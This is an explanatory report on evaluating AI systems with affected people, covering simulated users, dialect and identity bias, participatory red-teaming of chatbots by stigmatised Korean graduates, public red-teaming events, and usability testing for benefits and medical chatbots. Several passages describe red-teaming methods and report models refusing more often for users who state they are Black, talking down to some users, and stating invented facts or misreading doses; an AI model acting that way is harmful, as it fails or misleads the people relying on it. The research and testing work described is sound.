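The study covered writing tasks and only the first answer in each conversation, so it does not show how often people would get what they needed after a few more messages. The translations may also differ from what Chinese speakers would write in English. Some of the least fluent versions were deliberately vague, so part of the effect may come from missing information.

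Another method is to add a description of an invented user, such as someone with little education or poor English, to an otherwise identical question. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models answered such users less accurately, refused their questions more often and were more likely to talk down to them. These findings are a useful warning, but people rarely introduce themselves this way.

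Haq and Saldías tested whether it matters how a model learns about the user's identity. They collected more than 24,000 responses from two models to prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user stated that he was Black, Singaporean or White. In others, he said nothing about himself but wrote in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard English. Saying that he was Black made the models more likely to refuse. Writing in dialect reduced refusals almost to zero but also made the answers more negative in tone.

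A developer who tested only stated identity would conclude that the models were too cautious with Black users, while one who tested only dialect might conclude they were not cautious enough. The dialect prompts were also synthetic, and used a few conspicuous features of the dialect rather than reproducing natural speech. To find out how the models respond to real AAVE speakers, someone would have to collect messages those speakers write.

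### When simulated users are useful

Simulated users are cheap, and a team can repeat a test with them after every change to the system, whereas recruiting people each time would be impractical. Dangerous advice, such as telling someone with a brain haemorrhage to sleep it off, also can't harm a simulated patient. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) cites this safety as a reason to use simulation while a model is still undertrained.

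Researchers can also use a simulation to change who the user is while keeping everything else the same. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that three models treated the same symptoms as more or less urgent depending on the patient's gender. Each model received the same account of a two-week headache with blurred vision and nausea. Only the patient's demographic profile changed, and the researchers repeated each version 30 times per model. Real patients would also differ in their symptoms and wording, which would make the effect of gender much harder to isolate.

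Even an inaccurate simulation can help a developer choose between two designs. If simulated users succeed 70% of the time with design A and 60% with design B, while people succeed 50% and 40% of the time, the simulation is 20 points too optimistic about both but still picks the better design. If people instead succeeded 60% of the time with B, the simulation would be accurate about B but would pick the wrong design. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) studies whether models can replace people in comparing explanations of AI decisions, and works out when such rankings hold. Across 14 models and five earlier studies with people, agreement between the models and people varied with both the model and the task.

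Simulations seem to be worse at predicting differences between groups than at predicting overall effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interaction effects. An interaction occurs when the effect of one thing depends on another, such as when a chatbot helps fluent English speakers but not people still learning the language. The model also tended to exaggerate effects and to find some where the original researchers had found none. The lower accuracy on interactions is a serious weakness for testing high-stakes systems, because when a system fails some groups more often than others, that difference is an interaction.

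Training a simulator on real conversations can make it more useful. Suh and colleagues trained an AI assistant with different simulators and then asked 283 people to compare the results. When the simulator was a model that had simply been told to act like a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, which is no clear improvement. When the simulator had been trained on messages from real chatbot users, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. But such a simulator can learn only from people who already use chatbots. To simulate claimants who avoid chatbots, a developer would first have to find those claimants and record how they write, and at that point it might be easier to have them test the system directly.

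Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. For a system that decides about benefits or medical care, it would make sense to choose many of these people from the groups the simulation represents least reliably. A developer also has to decide what a simulated claimant knows and what obstacles she faces. If nobody thinks to specify that her phone is out of credit or that she shares it with her sister, the simulation will leave it out, whereas someone watching a real claimant try to use the system would probably find out within minutes.

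## Red-teaming by people the system may harm

A claimant who tries out a benefits chatbot will run into the problems that come up in her own use of it. She probably won't discover what answers employers get from the same chatbot about people who have been on benefits, because she has no reason to ask. A participatory red-teaming session gives her a reason to ask about this.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes such sessions in unusual detail. The testers were 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans often assume that people who studied at these universities, which have the derogatory name *jibangdae*, are less able. Employers may screen them out or rate them below graduates of elite universities for the same work, and the stigma also affects dating and marriage.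 The testers tried to get commercial chatbots to express this prejudice.

### A session from recruitment to report

The researchers advertised on two online forums, one for professionals and one for students, and warned that the study might involve offensive material about people's education. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, they chose 20. Applicants described how the stereotype had upset them, so that the researchers could judge whether they had relevant lived experience, and filled in a questionnaire about symptoms of trauma. The researchers excluded seven people who reported signs such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness to danger, and gave them information about counselling. Each tester received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour.

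Excluding people at risk of trauma is sensible, but it can remove the people discrimination has hurt most. The rule excluded only seven people here. In a test of an asylum system, it would probably exclude a large share of the people the system is for. Organisers could offer those excluded a less exposed role, such as suggesting situations for others to test.

Training took 20 minutes. The researchers explained how AI systems can be biased, what red-teaming is for, and how to record and rate an answer. They also provided optional templates that showed general approaches, using unrelated subjects to avoid steering the testers. Testers later said that examples about their own stereotype would have been more useful. Such examples are easier to learn from, but testers may copy them and find only variations on problems the organisers already knew about.

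Each tester then had 45 minutes with a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT. Their conversations averaged about seven turns, and they followed up on the chatbot's answers. Many failed at first but improved quickly after their first success.

For each attempt, the tester saved the conversation, marked the most important passages, named the stereotype involved and explained the rating. The rating scale had four points, from definitely not breaking the rule to definitely breaking it, plus an option for answers too ambiguous to judge. The explanations are important because a developer who sees only a score may not understand what was wrong with the answer.

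Testers in Korea rated their own conversations. In *STAR*, a method developed at Google (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), two other people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both arguments and gave a separate judgement. This takes more time, but it keeps a minority view on record, where a simple majority vote would hide it.

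After the Korean task, testers did a five-minute breathing exercise, then had an interview and a debriefing. The researchers explained the purpose of the study, reassured testers that discomfort was a normal reaction and told them where to get free counselling. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress during the session. Testers could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and one stopped ten minutes early.

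Organisers should end by passing the findings to the developer. Kim and colleagues used chatbots that were already on the market, and they describe no such step. Organisers could borrow coordinated disclosure from software security. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, explains that in this procedure testers report a flaw to the developer before they make it public. This gives the two sides time to discuss whether it is a flaw at all, which is especially useful when people disagree about what counts as harm.

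### What the Korean testers found

The testers made 82 attempts and rated 52 (63%) as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as unsuccessful. No one else checked these ratings. The testers were trying to provoke the chatbots, so the success rate does not measure how often chatbots insult regional graduates in ordinary conversations.

The most common problem in the records was an answer that presumed that regional universities or their students were inferior. In 17 cases the chatbot added a prejudice that the tester had not supplied. Other answers described real discrimination but presented it as unavoidable, and some advised graduates to overcome it by their own efforts. Testers consistently considered this advice harmful because it treated a social problem as a personal one. A filter for insults would miss it, and an outsider might even find it encouraging.

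Several testers drew on their own experience. One worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so he based a scenario on this. A developer who had never looked for tutoring work might not have thought of it.

Even with lived experience, testers found it hard to judge answers that supported the stereotype with statistics or a calm argument. Many tried to put their feelings aside and rated such answers as safe even though they found them upsetting. Others began to wonder whether the chatbot was right.

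The study also had no comparison group of outsiders. Graduates of elite Seoul universities, given the same training and time, might have produced just as many harmful answers, or different ones. The results show that people without technical expertise can find this kind of harm after 20 minutes of training, but not that people from the stigmatised group find more of it than others would.

### Distress and a sense of agency

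Testers completed psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Kim and colleagues report the changes as effect sizes, calculated as

d = average change ÷ standard deviation of the changes.

| Measure | Change | Size of effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 |

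Collective self-esteem is how people regard their group and how they think others regard it. By the usual conventions, the first two effects are large. If the changes in distress followed a bell curve, a d of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of testers ended the task more distressed than they began. A modest rise in nearly everyone also produces a large d, so this would not mean that they were all severely distressed.

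The fall in collective self-esteem is less certain. It only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested several measures, any of which could have changed by chance. They found no significant change in personal self-esteem, but a study of 20 people can easily miss a small effect.

Five of the 20 testers had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heartbeat and began to accept the discriminatory answers instead of contesting them. Another, who failed at every attempt, felt ashamed of having to keep trying to make the chatbot agree that he was inferior. None later reported lasting distress, but the researchers did not follow up systematically. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the distress came from reading insults about one's own group and how much from 45 minutes of demanding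 work with offensive material.

Some testers took the answers as evidence of what other people secretly thought. "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said, because she knew the chatbot had learned from what people write. Better training might have helped her. Before the session starts, a trainer can explain that a chatbot's answers don't measure public opinion when someone has pushed it into playing a bigot. Kim and colleagues recommend more teaching of this kind, along with some history of the discrimination involved.

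In the interviews, testers also described benefits. They felt proud of their skill, became more critical of AI and believed they were protecting people like themselves. Most were willing to take part again. One said the answers hurt her but she was proud of completing the attack. The researchers call this a gain in agency, though they did not measure agency with a questionnaire. Testers may also have spoken well of the project because they were talking to the people running it. Still, 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, which suggests they found the work worthwhile.

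Organisers could reduce the burden on testers by changing what counts as success. The testers in Korea succeeded only when a chatbot demeaned them, and some were relieved when they failed. Kim and colleagues suggest also rewarding testers for recording good answers, which would give developers examples to learn from. Developers seem to need them, because the safe answers in the study were so repetitive that one tester found them hypocritical, while the harmful answers were varied.

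Nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, because the study used all of them at once. Having a trained person watch each tester is expensive, so a large programme might have to rely on shorter sessions, regular breaks and follow-up calls, as some companies do for people who moderate violent content. Pay should cover the emotional work as well as the time. Weidinger and colleagues paid testers at least a local living wage and gave them rest and the option to withdraw, which is a reasonable minimum.

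The psychological strain on testers also depends on what they test. A disabled person who tests whether a benefits chatbot treats claimants as frauds may have to read accusations she has heard before. Checking whether it gives the right appeal deadline may only be tedious.

### Whether testers from the targeted group find more

Weidinger and colleagues made the comparison that the Korean study lacks, although their results are from January 2024 and the model they tested is now old. Their 227 testers produced 8,360 conversations. Each tester received computer-generated instructions on which of the company's rules to try to make the model break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which race or gender to target. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the hate speech and stereotype attacks, and outsiders carried out the other half.

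The researchers found no significant difference in how often the two sets of testers succeeded, but the background of the people who rated the conversations made a difference.

| Rule | Raters from the targeted group who judged it broken | Other raters who judged it broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

The difference for stereotypes could easily be due to chance. For the two rules combined, raters from the targeted group judged the rule broken in 45% of cases. For the other raters, the paper gives 39% in its table and 30% in its text. The 39% figure fits the separate results better.

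An organisation that can afford only a few testers from an affected group might therefore learn more by asking them to judge answers than to provoke them. But the instructions told everyone what to look for, which may have reduced the advantage of lived experience. The Korean testers chose their own situations, and knowing about the tutoring market helped them choose.

Testers who flag more outputs are not necessarily more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people whom hate speech targets have more authority to say what counts as hate speech against them. This argument is persuasive for insults, but much less so for whether a chatbot has correctly explained who qualifies for a benefit, because the law determines the correct answer. In that case, claimants can contribute more by choosing the questions than by judging the answers, since they know what people in their position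 need to ask.

It is also hard to predict what members of a group will notice. In the Google study, insiders were more likely than outsiders to object to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a prejudiced remark, but the Korean testers, who were insiders, often objected to this too. So a developer can't replace affected testers with a general list of what insiders care about.

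The Google study found no significant difference between races or between genders in how often the model produced hateful or stereotyped text about them. But when the researchers looked at race and gender together, they found that the model was more likely to produce such text about some groups of non-White women. The chest X-ray models had a similar weakness, with the largest gap for Black women. Finding such problems requires testers from narrower groups, who are harder to recruit. Even Google could not find as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as it wanted.

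### Public red-teaming events

Public events bring in many more people. The best known took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large US computer-security conference. AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI invited the public to look for 21 kinds of flaw in models from eight major developers. They ran it as a contest with points and later published the conversations, which became the basis for a programme that paid people to find flaws.

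Singh and colleagues, from the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit ARVA, observed this event and two others and interviewed 26 practitioners and participants. ARVA had helped to host the DEF CON event, so the researchers were not fully independent of it.

The other two events gave more weight to what participants already knew. In the AI Democracy Projects, state and local election officials joined researchers and journalists to test five models. They asked each model the same election questions and rated the answers for accuracy, bias, completeness and harm. Election officials know what voters ask and the correct answers, so they can spot mistakes that a security expert would miss. In the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma, SeedAI and the group Black Tech Street combined attempts to break AI systems with tests of their use for purposes that mattered to Black residents.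 Humane Intelligence has also worked with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on an exercise in which scientists tested how models handle scientific disinformation.

A contest encourages people to look for some flaws more than others. Weidinger and colleagues compared the subjects of conversations from three red-teaming efforts (the DEF CON contest, their own project and an earlier one at Anthropic) with those of conversations in which ordinary users had reported a problem. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the user-reported sample, but only 0.4% of the DEF CON sample and about 1% or less of the other two. Many DEF CON participants instead tried to obtain passwords or personal data.

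These figures partly reflect the tasks that the organisers set, but they still suggest that red-teaming can miss much of what goes wrong for people who simply want help, such as a claimant asking what to do about a late payment. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," one practitioner told Singh and colleagues. Another, an expert in auditing algorithms, wanted evaluators first to try to imagine how people will use a system and what might happen, and then to study what happens to them after release.

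Public events also tend to come late. Most practitioners interviewed thought red-teaming worked best shortly before release, once other checks were complete, and one practitioner's team red-teamed only major releases because of the expense and delay. But public events are easier to organise once the system is already available. As a result, the public usually criticises a finished product and has little influence on its design. Participants may still learn a good deal about AI, which Singh and colleagues count as a benefit, but this doesn't in itself make the system more reliable.

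### Why organisations leave these testers out

Two interview studies help explain why such testers are still rare. *Organization Matters* is based on interviews with 17 people in China who do red-teaming or related work. Most described testing that began after the system was built, sometimes just before its release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a delayed launch.

Managers sometimes made it clear that they did not want testers to find weaknesses. One tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defending team win because "it would avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". In another case, testers found that they could interrupt a weather-prediction system and that the defenders could not fix the weakness. Company leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. A company that treats its own testers this way has little reason to invite outsiders, who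 would be harder to silence.

Outside rules did not necessarily create a better incentive. An engineer at an online retailer said the company would aim to be the second worst in its industry on safety. That would be enough to avoid the regulator's attention, and she believed being the safest would make the product less appealing to customers.

Few of the red-teamers used research on users to decide what to test. When asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague and varied answers, such as teenagers, people who easily believe others, or only the customers of their own platform. One company brought users into its red team but chose especially aggressive ones to act as attackers. Another asked psychologists to help with a therapy chatbot. They suggested standard questionnaires, which users found confusing or unsatisfying when the chatbot sent them. People who might use the chatbot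 would have been better placed than psychologists to say how it felt to receive those questions from a machine.

Most of the companies also gave their own testers no formal psychological support. Testers looked after one another or kept quiet, and in one organisation the whole red team consisted of part-time interns. An employer that does not protect its staff from the effects of this work is not ready to offer it to vulnerable people. The therapy company, by contrast, arranged for a counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress.

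These accounts come from a small group with an average age of 26, more than half of whom had done the work for less than a year. They show how testing can go wrong inside an organisation but not how often it does.

The second study shows that affected people can be missing even before an organisation starts testing. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners about collections of red-teaming prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Twenty saw red-teaming mainly as a search problem, aiming to cover as many possible failures as efficiently as they could. They generally did not ask who would suffer from a failure. Some said experts from other fields would be useful, but none had worked with any on red-teaming.

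Their choices can affect many later tests. Ten of the 22 reused existing collections, usually along with their definitions of harm. One team building a collection about stigma gathered examples by asking people and reading papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. That selection might well have excluded prejudice against graduates of regional Korean universities.

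Some practitioners had a more practical reason for using few people. One had helped run a competition that generated more than two million conversations, which only software could realistically sort. People can still check a sample, though. The practitioners who did use human judges seldom had criteria for choosing them. One described his judges as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English. They would be poor judges of whether someone with little schooling could understand an answer.

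Only three of the 22 worked in industry, so the study reveals more about public collections than about what companies do privately.

### Harms that come from the institution

Red-teaming a chatbot usually means typing messages and examining the replies. Critics object that this tests only the model, while much of the harm to low-power people comes from the institution that uses it. With Robodebt, for example, a tester with access only to the software could have confirmed that it averaged people's income as its designers intended, but she would not have learned about the legal advice against averaging or the limits on what staff could check. If the department had then announced that welfare recipients had tested the system, the exercise would have become participation washing.

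Singh and colleagues reply that red-teaming can be broader. In the armed forces and in computer security, red teams also examine an organisation's people and procedures. One security specialist they interviewed saw the role as warning the organisation that it had to assess its risks, not as attacking models.

They describe three established methods, two of which do not require access to a model. In an alternative analysis, someone makes the strongest possible case against the prevailing view. In a simulation, people act out a situation or imagine that a plan has already failed and work out why. The third method, a vulnerability probe, tests how a system behaves under rare or extreme conditions or under attack. Typing hostile messages to a chatbot is one example.

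In 2015, for example, the Australian department could have asked a group of casual workers, benefits staff and welfare lawyers to imagine that it was 2019 and the scheme had collapsed. The workers could have raised their irregular pay and missing payslips, and the staff could have predicted how many people would phone and how few would get through. The lawyers could have asked which law allowed the department to average people's income. Nobody would have needed to write a hostile prompt or read insults about themselves, so the session would probably have been less distressing than the one in Korea.

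This answers the objection about method well, but it gives testers no power over the institution. To examine procedures, testers need internal rules, staff instructions and appeal records, and the institution decides whether to share these. It can also narrow the exercise when the findings become inconvenient, as the leaders of the weather project did. Singh and colleagues support their case with interviews, observation and the history of red-teaming, but they do not compare broad and narrow exercises to see which find more.

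Another difficulty is that red teams traditionally exist to help an organisation succeed. They are supposed to think independently but share its basic goal, which claimants may not. After examining a fraud model, claimants might conclude that the agency should not score people at all. A red team whose task is to improve the model can't report that conclusion unless the organisers include it as a possible finding before the session begins.

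## Usability testing with marginalised groups

OpenAI began a loose, large-scale usability test with blind people in March 2023, six months before it widely released the version of GPT-4 that interprets pictures. Its partner was Be My Eyes, whose app describes photographs that blind users take with their phones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried the new tool until early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day.

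The testers found that the model could state errors confidently, as when it told one of them about a menu item that did not exist. OpenAI reports that errors became rarer and less serious during the test, but gives no figures. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street, and let them switch to a human volunteer. Testers also repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own, which OpenAI had treated cautiously because of privacy and bias. In response, OpenAI began designing a way for the model to describe people without naming them. Sighted red teamers would have had little reason to count a refusal to describe a face as a failure.

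In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), twenty blind and low-vision people used a similar app, based on the later model GPT-4o, in their daily lives for two weeks and submitted 551 diary entries. The app's first descriptions of photographs were very accurate, but 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong. Some of the mistakes concerned medicine, such as reading a 100 mg dose as 200 mg. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5 on average.

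The researchers could catch these errors because they had the photographs. Someone who cannot see a label cannot report that the app misread it, so the testers in 2023 probably missed many such errors. Newer models may make fewer of them, but a test that relies on users' reports will have the same weakness. All 20 participants were also experienced with such apps, so the study provides little evidence about beginners' difficulties.

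### How a session works

A moderator gives the participant a realistic task, such as reporting a change in earnings, and then mostly keeps quiet. An observer notes where she hesitates, makes a mistake or gives up. *Designing an AI-Enhanced Public Health Care Platform for the Rapidly Aging Population*, a South Korean study plan, is fairly typical. Eight to ten older adults will log in to an app, set a medication reminder and ask a chatbot about their health. They will say what they are thinking while software records their screens. Afterwards they will answer interview questions and fill in the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The researchers consider 68 or more acceptable.

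Much of this has to change for people who read poorly, speak another language, have a disability or fear the organisation behind the system. Finding them is the first difficulty. Researchers often recruit from online panels, whose members are used to computers and to being studied. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, accepted only native English speakers who had completed at least 200 studies. Half of its 180 participants used AI every day.

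Local organisations can reach people who would never join a panel. Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues (2026), in *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities*, worked with a youth arts organisation in Ocean View, a low-income community in Cape Town. Its leaders helped set the selection criteria, recruited 24 people and helped run three design workshops, each lasting six or seven hours. Participants had to be free on all three dates, but attendance still fell from one workshop to the next. A single one-hour session would better suit people with children or irregular shifts. Recruiting through several unrelated organisations also helps, since people who get help from the same adviser may all avoid the same problem.

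An interpreter should translate what the participant and the system say without explaining it, because otherwise the test partly measures the interpreter's skill at explaining. A relative is a poor choice of interpreter if the participant would rather not discuss her income in front of him. But if she would normally ask a cousin for help, a second session with the cousin there is worth running. Tests should check both whether participants can make themselves understood and whether they understand the replies. In *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026), a very small study, four participants got useful replies from a chatbot despite writing in broken English. Three found it hard at first to write detailed requests in English, and one did not understand some of the words in the replies.

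For people with low literacy, the moderator can read the tasks and consent form aloud and replace the questionnaire with a conversation. Thinking aloud is tiring in a second language, so the moderator may do better to watch first and ask questions later. Disabled participants need their own screen readers or other aids, and may also need more time or a home visit.

Participants should also use their own phones where possible. An old phone may have a cracked screen, no free storage and a browser that cannot open the agency's form. Testing on a new phone over office wifi would miss these problems. Oluwatuyi and colleagues gave each participant R200 of airtime (about $12) on top of a R300 payment. Partnership on AI recommends that organisers also budget for travel, childcare and translation.

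Paying participants can create problems for those on benefits. If a claimant's benefit falls by 55p for every pound she earns, a £60 fee is worth only £27 to her, and she may have to report it. Before recruiting anyone, organisers should find out how the benefits authority treats such payments, and they should explain this to participants in writing. Covering expenses or paying in vouchers may help, but the authority may count vouchers as income too.

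If a claimant has to declare her payment for taking part, the agency will learn that she took part, which matters if she is afraid of it. A claimant who admits that she never understood the rules on reporting income may worry that she has confessed to breaking them. An independent organisation should therefore run the sessions without agency staff watching, keep the names and give the agency only the findings. Removing names may not be enough in a small group, because a report that mentions a Tigrinya speaker in a wheelchair could identify her. Moderators also need to explain at the start whether the law requires them to pass on anything participants say.

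Testing with an invented claim on a separate copy of the website keeps mistakes out of a participant's real file. The claim should include the difficulties the participant actually has, such as having no proof of address.

### Testing a letter about a benefit decision

Good measures for a system that can take away someone's income are whether people complete the task, understand the decision correctly, notice a mistake in it and get the mistake corrected. A satisfaction score is a poor substitute for these measures. A letter explaining an automated decision is a good way to test all four.

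*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) describes applicants for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, who struggled with the official language of decision letters and with unexplained calculations. One wondered whether a caseworker would treat a loan from a relative as income.

In this invented example, a benefit pays £500 a month and falls by 50p for every pound earned above £100. Each tester gets a payslip for £240 and a letter saying that, because she earned £420, she will receive £340:

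payment in the letter = 500 − 0.5 × (420 − 100) = £340

correct payment = 500 − 0.5 × (240 − 100) = £430.

The organisers have swapped two digits, which would cost her £90. They do not tell her to look for an error, since a real claimant would get no such hint. *Is That Clear?* also did not mention errors in its instructions, and it paid a bonus for careful work to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks.

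The moderator then asks the tester to explain the letter as she would to a friend, and what she would do next. This is more informative than asking whether she understood, because people often say yes out of politeness or embarrassment. If she wants to challenge the decision, she can use a working copy of the online form or call a telephone line with a realistic wait. Of 20 testers, the results might be:

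| What the tester did | Number |
|---|---|
| Read the letter and said that the payment had fallen | 18 |
| Explained why it had fallen | 12 |
| Noticed that the earnings were wrong | 8 |
| Found out how to challenge the decision, and by when | 5 |
| Sent a valid challenge with the payslip | 3 |

An agency that measured only whether people read the letter and grasped its main message would report a 90% success rate, although only 15% of testers would have got their money back. The table also shows what to fix first. Six people do not understand the explanation, so the letter should set out the calculation. Four more understand the reason but do not notice that the figure is wrong, and a line asking them to compare it with their payslip might help.

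Another 20 testers should get a correct letter. If four of them also say that the earnings are wrong, some of the eight who caught the real error may simply have distrusted the office. Testing groups this small is useful for finding problems but not for measuring them precisely. If three testers in 20 succeed, the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%.

Planting an error matters most when participants know little about the subject. In *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026), people tried a chatbot that explains Quebec insurance contracts. Most trusted it, and one was glad to be able to ask basic questions "without feeling stupid". It was the more knowledgeable participants who noticed serious errors, such as an exclusion the chatbot had invented for the province's standard car insurance.

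Reading the letter during an hour in a quiet room is still easier than dealing with it in real life, where a claimant may open it after a night shift, put it in a drawer and miss the deadline. Organisers could let testers take the letter home and check a week later who has responded. They should make it very clear that the case is invented and use the same safeguards against distress as in red-teaming, because a letter about lost benefits can upset someone who has received a real one.

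### Tests of chatbots for patients and residents

Companies and hospitals often use easier measures. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-release test of an assistant that explains medical test results. Patients at a California health system asked it about their own results in a copy of the hospital's website, and 131 completed a survey. They gave it an average of 81 on the System Usability Scale, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again.

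These are good scores, but 82% of the participants had a degree. Apart from some initial checks, nobody logged the assistant's answers or systematically reviewed them for errors, so the study shows that patients liked the assistant but not that they learned the right things from it. Only about 23 participants had no degree. They were keener to use the assistant again, which the researchers see as a sign that it could help underserved patients. That may be true, but these participants may also have been less able to tell when it was wrong.

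The company behind the software has since started testing it in thousands of simulated conversations with AI-generated patients of different ages and literacy levels. Another AI grades the answers, and people periodically check the grading. This should catch many errors in the answers, but simulated patients are a doubtful guide to what real patients will fail to ask.

Testing with real users can reveal problems that simulations miss. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical chatbot that 36 patients, caregivers and community health workers helped to design. It gave no unsafe or invented answers in 1,200 conversations with simulated patients. When the team then tested it with 20 patients in Beijing, 12 of them, mostly older people or people with low literacy, preferred speaking to typing. In a later rural pilot,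 only four of ten people in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing could finish their consultations, because the network was too poor.

Testing with only ten people exposed a problem that 1,200 simulated conversations had not. The developers added speech recognition and made the chatbot work better with weak or interrupted connections. In the later trial with 2,113 people, network problems caused only 1.0% of urban and 1.7% of rural participants to drop out. This is a large improvement, although conditions in the trial may have been better than in the mountains.

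The trial tested short training videos, which improved people's awareness of their health needs, as judged from their conversations. The gain was 0.73 points for urban participants and 0.53 for rural ones, who had the least access to doctors. Because everyone used the same chatbot, the trial does not show how much difference the patients' help with its design made.

Sometimes the task in a usability test is too narrow. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, DiSalvo and colleagues, 2025) used survey data and 16 interviews to study a US city's chatbot for non-emergency services. The chatbot's design favoured completing individual requests quickly and neglected the way residents discuss problems together. A moderator who asks a resident to report a broken streetlight would count a completed report as a success, and might never learn that people on the street have been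 complaining about the lights for months.

### Fifteen people per user group

Medical devices have the most developed rules for this kind of testing. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that manufacturers first identify critical tasks, those that could seriously harm the patient or user if done wrongly or not at all. Before seeking approval, the manufacturer tests every critical task with the finished design, under realistic conditions. Participants work without help and do not think aloud, because that would change how they behave. The company's own employees should almost never take part.

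The test should include at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or if their characteristics would probably affect how they use the device. Nurses and patients are separate groups, as are adults and children, and differences in literacy or eyesight can also matter. A test of a device for managing diabetes should include people whose sight or sense of touch the disease has damaged. A manufacturer that decides not to design for them should say on the label which abilities a user needs. A benefits agency cannot exclude claimants in this way, because they cannot go to another agency.

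The figure of 15 comes largely from the experiment with 60 users that cast doubt on panels of five. Panels of 15 found 97% of the problems on average and never less than 90%, while panels of 30 found only about two percentage points more on average. The FDA acknowledges that no formula gives the right number for a given device and calls 15 a "practical minimum". The percentages also cover only the problems that those 60 people encountered with one piece of software.

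There is no pass mark, because the purpose is to find out why people make dangerous mistakes. In one of the FDA's invented examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. Interviews show that the options on the screen confused them and two other participants, who avoided the mistake. The manufacturer changes the screen and tests it again. For a high-stakes AI system, this approach would be much better than aiming for a satisfaction score.

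The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026, mainly to update its terminology. The core expectations have not changed, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). Separate guidance from May explains which results manufacturers should submit. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) notes that a company may now be able to leave out its final test data if, for example, similar designs have a long record of safe use. Lenz advises companies to have the data ready anyway, since the FDA's reviewers usually expect to see them.

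Usability tests of a medical device may not include the patient. The 2016 guidance defines a user as anyone who "operates or handles" the device. That includes a patient who measures her own blood oxygen, but not one whose oxygen level a nurse is checking. Fifteen nurses could attach a pulse oximeter and read it correctly even though it overestimated the oxygen in a dark-skinned patient's blood. Manufacturers test accuracy separately, and an unconscious patient can hardly take part in a usability test. But a conscious patient could help show whether people like her understand the result and feel able to say that something is wrong.

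### Rare and unequal errors

A fault that affects one user in a hundred has an 86% chance of affecting none of the 15 testers. The FDA's answer is to stage rare but dangerous situations, much as the benefits office planted a wrong figure in its letter. This shows how people cope with failures the organisers have thought of, but it does not reveal unforeseen failures or how often any failure will occur.

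Fifteen people per group are also too few to compare error rates, but their sessions can suggest what to compare. If five of 15 Somali speakers fail to report their earnings correctly, the organisers can watch the recordings for a common cause, such as a mistranslated word, and then check a much larger set of records.

### Scores that applicants never see

Usability tests are least suited to systems that the people affected never use. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to examine one such system with homeless people. A US county that could house fewer than half of those who needed it used an algorithm to prioritise applicants. A worker ran the algorithm, which used government records to predict whether an applicant who remained homeless would, within a year, make more than four emergency room visits,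 enter a psychiatric hospital or go to jail. The resulting score, from 1 to 10, determined which waiting lists the applicant joined.

The researchers interviewed 12 people who were or had been homeless, four county workers and five people from charities. They turned the county's technical reports into eight short comic strips, each about one part of the system, such as what it predicts or which data it uses. Each strip stopped before showing the county's choice, and the participant suggested what should happen next. The researchers then showed what the county had done. The pictures helped people who had trouble reading, and a fictional main character let participants discuss homelessness without talking about themselves.

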